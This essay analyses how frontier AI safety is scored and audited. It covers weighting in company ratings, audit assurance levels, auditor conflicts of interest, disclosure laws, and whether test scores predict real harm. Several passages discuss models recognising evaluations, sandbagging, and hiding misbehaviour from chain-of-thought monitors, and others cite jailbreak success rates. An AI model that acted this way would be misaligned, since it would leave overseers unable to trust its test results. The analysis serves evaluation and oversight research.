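| | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Equal weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34.25% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33.25% |

Suppose a regulator thinks that finding risks matters more than governance, and changes the weights to 35%, 25%, 25% and 15%. Anthropic's score becomes

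0.35 × 26 + 0.25 × 21 + 0.25 × 41 + 0.15 × 49 = 31.95%,

and OpenAI's becomes

0.35 × 32 + 0.25 × 28 + 0.25 × 38 + 0.15 × 35 = 32.95%.

The one-point lead has changed hands, and neither company has changed a word of its policy.

The less weight has to move to flip a ranking, the more fragile the ranking is. Anthropic is 6 points behind on identification and 14 ahead on governance, so each percentage point of weight moved from governance to identification cuts its overall lead by 0.2 points. That lead is 1 point, so moving 5 percentage points of weight would bring the two companies level. Nobody could show that a weight of 25% is right and 30% is wrong. Cohere, at 8%, is behind Anthropic on every dimension, so no choice of weights could put it ahead.

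Equal weights at the top can also conceal unequal ones below. A grading sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025) shows how SaferAI divided up its 25% for risk identification. Covering the risks already known from the literature had a weight of 50% within a group that had 40% of the dimension, so it contributed

0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 5%

of the total score. Everything a company does to find unknown risks had 20% of the dimension, which also comes to 5%. A company could therefore gain as much from listing familiar dangers thoroughly as from a whole programme for discovering new ones. There may be a good argument for that, but a reader who sees only "25%" won't know that there is anything to argue about.

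The Future of Life Institute sets no fixed weights within domains and lets each reviewer decide what matters most. It therefore doesn't have to defend specific weights, but two reviewers who agree about a company's conduct may still give it different grades. In the "current harms" domain, reviewers have to weigh watermarks, user privacy and military contracts alongside HELM Safety, a collection of five benchmarks that Stanford researchers assembled in 2024. I don't know how many benchmark points should offset a contract for battlefield software, and I doubt the reviewers agree.

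### What an audit level means

Company ratings rely mainly on what companies make public. The Future of Life Institute says it must assume official reports are truthful and that it can't assess how well companies protect their model weights, so its grades can't replace RAND's security levels. An auditor with access to internal records could check both the reports and the protections.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how thorough an audit was and what the auditor had to take on trust.

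| Level | Duration | Access | Example of a supported conclusion | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, with safeguards on and off; some internal information | In three weeks of testing, the auditor found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
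| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Partial view of key systems; training and testing records; staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models; authority to examine any decision | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
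| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice | The company kept to agreed limits even if it tried to evade them | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

An auditor could reach AAL-3 and conclude, with great confidence, that a company's safeguards are very poor. The level alone therefore doesn't show that the safeguards are good, and anyone who quotes it should quote the finding too.

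At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value, while at AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of its tests. If the company has misreported 5 of 100 tests and the auditor repeats 10 at random, the chance of picking at least one misreported test is about 42%. Repeating 10 tests would very probably expose a company that misreports half its results, but would do little to deter one that misreports a few. If the company can influence which tests the auditor picks, the 42% chance could drop to zero. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-2 assumes the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor.

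They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all developers of the most capable models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. Current practice often falls short even of AAL-1. For example, SecureBio had four days to examine Astra, while an AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks.

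Brundage and colleagues want an audit to produce a report that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. This design is largely meant to prevent what they call abstraction errors, which are wrong conclusions that come from treating a part as if it were the whole, such as testing a model and then making claims about the company. A single score would make that mistake more likely because it leaves out what the auditor didn't examine. It would also have no obvious expiry date, whereas they want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when one of them stops being true. For example, the finding "The filter blocked our attacks in March" should stop counting when the company replaces the filter in April, but it is hard to see how anyone would adjust a score of 74 to reflect that change.

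### Auditor independence

An auditor has a reason to be lenient when the company it audits pays it and chooses the next auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. The requirements become stricter at higher levels. An AAL-1 auditor only has to disclose conflicts of interest in the usual way, an AAL-2 auditor also needs other sources of revenue, and at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company has to pay the auditor.

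The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their external testers. Payment doesn't prove bias, since testers need funding. Unpaid testers such as METR still depend on companies for access.

Graders and raters also have conflicts of interest, which they disclose fairly well. SaferAI helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company, to write its safety framework, and G42 then came third in SaferAI's ranking with a score of 24%. The help may simply have made the framework better by SaferAI's standards, but the ranking used those same standards. Employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA co-wrote AILuminate, and companies that sponsored the project could choose to have their systems included in the first results. One of the transparency index's authors joined Google after the team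 had finalised the scores.

The field is also small. Percy Liang of Stanford co-authored both AILuminate and the transparency index, Robert Trager of Oxford co-authored *Frontier AI Auditing* and reviewed the safety index, and two members of SaferAI's team co-authored the audit paper. I see no sign of impropriety. But the Future of Life Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of its evidence, from SaferAI. When both rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest in that category, a regulator should treat their agreement as somewhat less than two independent opinions.

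### What the law requires

Laws and proposed laws have so far concentrated on making companies write down and disclose what they do.

| Instrument | What developers must measure or disclose | Role of outside auditors |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model evaluations, including adversarial testing; serious incidents | No routine audit, but the EU's AI Office can evaluate a model itself |
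| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | A safety framework that meets set criteria, which goes to the AI Office | Independent external evaluation, with exceptions such as the one for "similarly safe" models |
| California SB 53 | A public safety framework that also covers models in internal use; summaries of risk assessments | No compulsory audit, but companies disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
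| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | A public safety framework; safety incidents | Relies mainly on the developer's own disclosures |
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Developers could seek a safety certificate | Private bodies with state approval would issue the certificates |
| California AB 1405, as introduced in 2025 | Nothing about models | Auditors of AI systems would have to join a state register |
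| White House accord, September 2026 (voluntary) | A pledge, with no legal force | Companies promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator |

The Future of Life Institute also gave its reviewers the relevant provisions of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as a guide to what companies owe the public, but told them not to use any of these laws as a marking scheme.

Neither the EU's rules nor the California and New York laws prescribe a common safety score. The AI Act comes closest, because it calls for standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but it doesn't name any. The laws instead use computing power to determine which models they cover. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. These thresholds don't measure how safe a model is.

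Without a common measure, a law can still hold a company to its own promises. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. I think this gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. It would be hard, if not impossible, to show that a company had broken a promise to "consider appropriate measures", but easier to show that it had broken a promise to pause development if a model solves 60% of a particular test. SaferAI's rating counters this incentive by marking down vague wording, but SaferAI can't fine companies.

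### One mandatory score or several measures

Regulators could go further and require every developer to publish the same score. The best argument for this is that people without technical training have to decide whether to release, buy or permit a system, and they can't get a yes or no from a page of percentages. MLCommons gives its overall grade for this reason. A single score also stops companies from advertising whichever of 20 results looks best. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public comparison, at least when it affects hiring or their relations with regulators.

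I find the arguments against a single overall score stronger. An average lets a strength in one area offset a failure in another. Anthropic's 2.66 in the safety index includes a D+ for existential safety, which covers its preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. If each company's overall grade were its lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie at D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six companies would fail. Both methods use the same evidence, and lawmakers who required one score would have to choose between them.

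Even two tests of the same protection can give results too different to combine. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over a conversation, on 15 models. In conversations, the attack success rate rose from 18.10% to 73.35% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro but fell by almost 35 percentage points against Amazon's Nova Lite. Cisco sells AI security products and has an interest in showing that standard benchmarks miss things, but differences this large in both directions are hard to dismiss. A combined score for Gemini would be inaccurate both for a service that answers one question at a time and for one that holds long conversations.

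The tests behind a compulsory score would also be hard to keep secret. MLCommons hides many of its prompts and the logic of its evaluator, because developers could otherwise tune their models to get a perfect mark. That is reasonable for a voluntary benchmark, but if a low grade kept a product off the market, the developer would want to see why it had failed, and a court would probably agree that it should. Every disclosure would make the next edition easier to game. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also points out that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks, so regulators would be committing to a formula without one.

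A law could get most of the benefit by standardising the individual measures instead. It could define, for example, how to count attempts in a prompt injection test and how to report a grader's errors, then set a separate pass mark for each serious danger. The hospital would still get a yes or a no. A chatbot that did badly on self-harm couldn't make up for it by refusing to write malware, and nobody would have to decide how to weigh one against the other. Choosing the pass marks would still be a political decision for regulators, but people could see what they had chosen.

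## Does a better score mean less risk?

A regulator who sets a pass mark for resistance to prompt injection expects the systems that meet it to do less harm than those that don't. That expectation rests on four claims:

1. The score improved.
2. Harmful behaviour is therefore rarer when people use the system.
3. Fewer people, or fewer AI agents, therefore succeed in causing harm.
4. The total amount of harm therefore falls.

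Careful measurement can establish that the score improved. Each of the other claims can be false even when the one before it is true.

### From the test to real use

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations, using one method that compared words and another that compared meanings. With both methods, the benchmark prompts had a similarity of almost 0.2 to each other but less than 0.06 to the real queries. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real queries, so even together they don't represent real use.

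Kaur acknowledges that the comparison is limited because the real queries come from ordinary users, and harmful requests should look different from questions about homework. The benchmarks might still resemble what attackers send, but checking that would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

Even a test with realistic prompts can cover topics in different proportions from real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) weights failures in each category by how often the subject comes up in real queries. Models refused sexual content and violent extremism at similar rates on a benchmark, but the weighted results imply that users would encounter harmful sexual content about ten times as often as violent extremist content.

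A model's test score can improve while its failure rate in use gets worse. Suppose a test has equal numbers of requests about fraud and extremism. The old model fails on 2% of the fraud requests and 6% of the extremism requests, and the new model fails on 3% and 1%. The average failure rate on the test halves, from 4% to 2%. But if real users make ten fraud requests for every one about extremism, the failure rate in use rises from 2.4% to 2.8%. The new model may still be preferable if failures on extremism requests do far more damage.

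A safeguard's score also applies only where the safeguard runs. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological filters came from a flag meant for employees, which also switched off logging, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the contractors' conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as suspicious. Reviewers read 62 closely, and the company found no clear malicious use. If there was no harm, that probably had more to do with Anthropic's vetting of the contractors than with the filters' test scores.

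### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness has troubled testers for at least a year. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research couldn't rule it out as a reason for Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates. With Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments (system card, quoted in Ivanov).

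Counting such remarks misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down, so Anthropic also looks for signs of suspicion in the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports such signs in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. A blog post, RoboRhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026), cites an Anthropic paper for a similar rate on problems in SWE-bench Verified, an ordinary programming benchmark. If that is right, models recognise some ordinary benchmarks as tests, as well as contrived safety scenarios.

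A rate of 29% need not distort a score much. Let *w* be the share of test runs in which the model is suspicious, and suppose it never misbehaves in those runs. If suspicion is unrelated to how tempting a scenario is, and the model is never suspicious in real use, then

rate in use = measured rate / (1 − *w*).

With *w* = 0.29, the misbehaviour rate in use is 1.4 times the measured rate. The error is far larger if the model recognises most of the scenarios in which it would misbehave. Suppose there are 10 such scenarios out of 100, that it would misbehave in 20% of runs of each, and that it recognises 9 of them as tests, along with 20 of the other scenarios. The overall awareness rate is again 29%, but the measured misbehaviour rate is 0.2% when the true rate is 2%. Testers therefore need to report awareness for each scenario.

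In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic concedes that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers think (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). It also discusses sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts, but it also wants arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring after release. A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did in one of the 2026 containment incidents.

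METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that evidence from outside the tests can matter a lot. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

The February 2026 risk report also argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports of such automation.

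A few weeks without a major incident are weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. By the rule of three, four such weeks would still be compatible with about 39 major incidents a year. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report.

### Forecasting from real conversations

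A developer can avoid many of these problems by testing on real traffic. The developer takes past conversations, removes the old model's last response, has the new model continue from that point, and grades the result. The mix of prompts then roughly matches real use, and the prompts contain fewer signs that the model is being tested.

OpenAI's replay of its staff's coding tasks produced 34 serious flags for Astra. If the flags were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 24 to 48, so chance alone could put a forecast for similar tasks off by 30% to 40%. That is precise enough to detect a doubling of the rate. The monitor's errors and any change in how people use the model would add to the uncertainty.

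Comparing forecasts for several models with what monitors find after release tests the forecasts directly. OpenAI reported a link between scores on one evaluation and behaviour in production, which supports using that score to rank models. The link doesn't show that anyone can predict how often that behaviour occurs, because a forecast could be ten times too low for every model and still rank them correctly.

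In a post on auditing, Anthropic asks two questions before a worrying transcript changes its view of deployment risk: whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would behave the same way there. Replaying old conversations largely settles the first question. The second is harder to answer when testing agents, because the tester has to simulate what the tools would have returned. Even in OpenAI's replay, Astra showed more evaluation awareness than its predecessor. Old conversations also leave out anything people will do only with the new model, and staff coding tasks rarely involve criminal users.

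### From a harmful answer to a successful attacker

A model that refuses part of a harmful request can still give more help than one that fully complies. *RefusalBench* (2026) sent identical biology prompts to 18 leading models and found that their rates of outright refusal differed by as much as 94.5 percentage points. Nine models partly complied with requests that could serve either research or misuse. The study did not assess whether those partial answers would help anyone cause harm, and leaves that to tests of their content.

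Uplift trials try to measure that help directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial for biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. For eight weeks, both groups worked on tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

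Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The trial was too small for tasks this difficult. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

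Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though chance could explain that gap. More of its members also reached each of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, except one. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it carries less weight than the planned one.

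In the trial, models with high benchmark scores in mid-2025 didn't make novices reliably competent in a laboratory. Some of the reasons may be temporary. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also often gave wrong answers in the DNA assembly task. Newer models and users with more practice might do much better, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial also didn't cover experts, obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory.

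The trial implies a limit on how much safeguards can help, because even a perfect filter could have removed only the help that the models gave. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely, blocking all of that help would have cut successes by about 29%, no matter how well the filter scored on a jailbreak test.

More recent private evidence may be worse. In a reply that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's strict biological filters. He cited "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and attempts at misuse that had been blocked. He gave no figures in that reply, so outsiders can't compare those trials with the one by Hong and colleagues.

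A success rate also misses some kinds of uplift. In its September report on real misuse, Anthropic (2026) judges uplift by speed, scale and depth. A fraudster who would have succeeded without AI may defraud ten times as many people with it, but a trial that records only whether he succeeded would show no uplift.

### Where refused attackers go

An attacker whom one model refuses may use another. Let *p*ₐ be an attacker's chance of success with an unprotected model, *p*ᵦ the chance with the best substitute, and *p*₀ the chance with no AI. If a share *s* of blocked attackers switch to the substitute, blocking one attacker lowers the expected number of successes by

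*p*ₐ − [*s**p*ᵦ + (1 − *s*)*p*₀].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 attackers each have a 3% chance of success with the unprotected model, 2% with a substitute and 1% with neither. A perfect safeguard would cut expected successes from 30 to 10 if nobody switched to the substitute, but only to 18 if 80% did. If the substitute became as good as the unprotected model and 80% still switched, expected successes would fall only to 26.

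Attackers blocked by a closed model's safeguards can switch to an open-weight model. On CAISI's benchmarks, DeepSeek's V4 Pro is about eight months behind American models. That is an average over many abilities, and the lag in a particular dangerous skill may be longer or shorter. If eight months is about right for a given ability, safeguards on a leading closed model delay attackers' access to it by roughly that long. The delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to fix software or prepare for an outbreak.

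Total harm also depends on how many people use a system. If the rate of harmful responses halves but use triples, the number of harmful responses rises by half. Better safeguards can lead to wider use. In the same reply, Amodei says Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but delayed their general release until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. Those safeguards made the models safer at any given level of use, but also led to far more people using them.

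Severity also matters, because a rare failure by a very capable model can do more damage than frequent failures by a weak one. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) judged the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview to be very low but higher than for earlier models.

### Turning attacker effort into expected harm

The most complete attempt to join these steps is a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated threshold. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts with a red team that tries to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards. The testers record how long each person takes to get each request answered, and add time for the accounts the developer would have banned. The result is a curve *E*(*r*), the time needed to get *r* requests through.

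Experts then estimate the other inputs: the number of attempts a year (*a*), the damage from each success (*D*), how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and the chance of success *p*(*t*) for someone who spends time *t*. If *f*(*t*) describes how attackers' time limits vary, the expected yearly harm is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The developer calculates *R* with the protected assistant and without any assistant, and the difference is the harm that the assistant adds. (The printed formula for the case without an assistant contains the success curve for an unprotected one, apparently by mistake.)

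The safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day with an unprotected assistant, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards they take longer but lead to the same chance of success:

*p*(protected, *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(unprotected, *r*/*Q*).

Every number in this example is invented. Attackers make 100 attempts a year, and each success does $1 billion of damage. Seventy percent of attackers give up after one month, 25% after three and 5% after twelve. Without AI, someone who works for *t* months succeeds with probability 0.01% × *t*². An AI assistant makes the work go three times as fast. Attackers can ignore the assistant, so their chance of success never falls below what it would be without AI.

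The average of *t*² is 0.7 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 + 0.05 × 144 = 10.15, so without AI there are about 0.10 successes a year. With an unprotected assistant there are nine times as many, because tripling the speed multiplies *t*² by nine.

| Situation | Expected harm per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---:|---:|
| No assistant | $102 million | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | $914 million | $812 million |
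| One jailbreak, 7 hours to find, works from then on | $898 million | $796 million |
| One hour of evasion for every hour of work | $228 million | $127 million |
| Two hours of evasion for every hour of work | $102 million | 0 |

Raising the time needed to find a universal jailbreak from ten minutes to seven hours, as in AISI's comparison, would lower expected harm by less than 2% here, because seven hours is little to someone who will work for months. If a novice needed 140 hours, the reduction would be about 27%. Safeguards reduce harm much more when attackers must repeatedly spend time on evasion, for instance because the developer keeps banning accounts and patching jailbreaks. They remove all the added harm once evasion takes as much time as the assistant saves.

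The number of attempts and the damage multiply everything else in the estimate, so they have the largest effect on the absolute figure. If experts' guesses for the number of attempts ranged from 10 to 1,000, the answer would vary by a factor of 100, and no test of the model could narrow that range. Attackers' persistence has the next largest effect. The 5% of attackers who work for a year cause 71% of the harm. If they were 10%, with fewer one-month attackers, the added harm in the fourth row would rise from $127 million to $216 million. A different guess about how long attackers persist would then make a developer with a threshold of $200 million fail instead of pass.

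Comparisons are more reliable because, if two assistants face the same attackers, *a* and *D* cancel out of the ratio of their risks. This doesn't hold if one assistant attracts more attackers, as a more capable one probably would.

The baseline depends on which other models attackers could use instead. Suppose an open-weight model already makes attackers twice as fast. The harm without the developer's assistant is then $406 million instead of $102 million, and the assistant in the fourth row adds nothing. So the less safe other developers' models are, the smaller each developer's contribution looks, even though total harm rises. Regulators need both the absolute and the marginal figure, and Anthropic's August report covers both, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

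Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say some of its assumptions are false, though developers can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that an assistant affects risk only by saving time, which leaves out assistants that let people do things they could never do alone. The safety case also requires the red team to keep searching after release and the developer to correct dangerous deployments within a month. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month response was fast enough, but it would be too slow for harms that take only a few days.

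### What medicine learned about proxies

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and many prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in about 1,500 patients whose irregular beats had responded to treatment. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

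Irregular heartbeats predicted death, and the drugs reduced them, but the drugs also affected the heart in other ways that killed people. Kaur draws on this branch of medicine for the rule that a proxy must predict the real outcome in the population of interest. CAST shows that this rule isn't enough. The treatment that improves the proxy must also improve the outcome, which a correlation between the two can't establish.

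AI safety training could fail in the same way. Suppose a monitor flags misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, and models with fewer flags generally behave better. A developer that penalised flagged reasoning in training would get fewer flags. But the model might still misbehave and just stop writing about it, which would make the misbehaviour harder to catch.

For common harms, a company could run a trial like CAST. It could apply a new fraud filter to a random half of its accounts first, then use bank reports rather than the filter's own flags to compare how many fraud victims were linked to each half. Nobody can do this for biological weapons because successful attacks are too rare to count, so the argument has to rely on intermediate measures such as uplift trials and attacker effort.

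### Improving the number without the system

Publishing a score gives developers a reason to improve the score itself. Kaur distinguishes behavioural safety, which is refusing particular wordings, from structural safety, which is avoiding the harm however someone asks for it. Training on well-known attacks can produce behavioural safety without structural safety. Developers can show this by reporting success rates for known and new attacks side by side. If known attacks work 1% of the time and new ones 30%, most of the apparent protection comes from training on the known attacks.

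Selection can also raise scores, even when no one intends to deceive. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety score. The scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and half of the variance is noise. On average, the best score will be about 3.1 points above the mean of the ten, but the released version's true score will be only about 1.5 points above it. Testing that version again on new prompts would remove the exaggeration.

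A company can change its result by moving the threshold. The Russian article on Anthropic's filters reports that its threshold for biological weapons used to cover models that significantly help attackers, and now covers only those that functionally replace scarce human expertise. The narrower definition may be justified, but a model below the new threshold isn't necessarily safer than one above the old threshold, so comparisons over time need a fixed definition.

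Kaur recommends that developers commit to their tests and decision rules in advance, and that independent bodies keep some prompts secret. Both measures would make the tests harder to game, but neither would help much if the model itself recognised the test.

### Bad scores are more trustworthy than good ones

A test that can't prove a system safe may still provide strong evidence that one is dangerous. Suppose that 40% of dangerous systems fail a test and only 5% of acceptable ones do. If a regulator initially thinks a system is 50% likely to be dangerous, a failure should raise that probability to 89%, while a pass should lower it only to 39%.

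Developers have a strong incentive to game safety tests. This makes a poor score even more informative relative to a good one, because the system scored poorly despite any such efforts. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak. That result was enough to show that its safeguards were weak, even without an estimate of total harm.

A bad score can mislead too. An agent may misbehave only in a scenario that would never arise in practice, and a grader may mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. People can usually tell whether either has happened by reading the transcripts of the failures, but a clean result leaves no failures to check.
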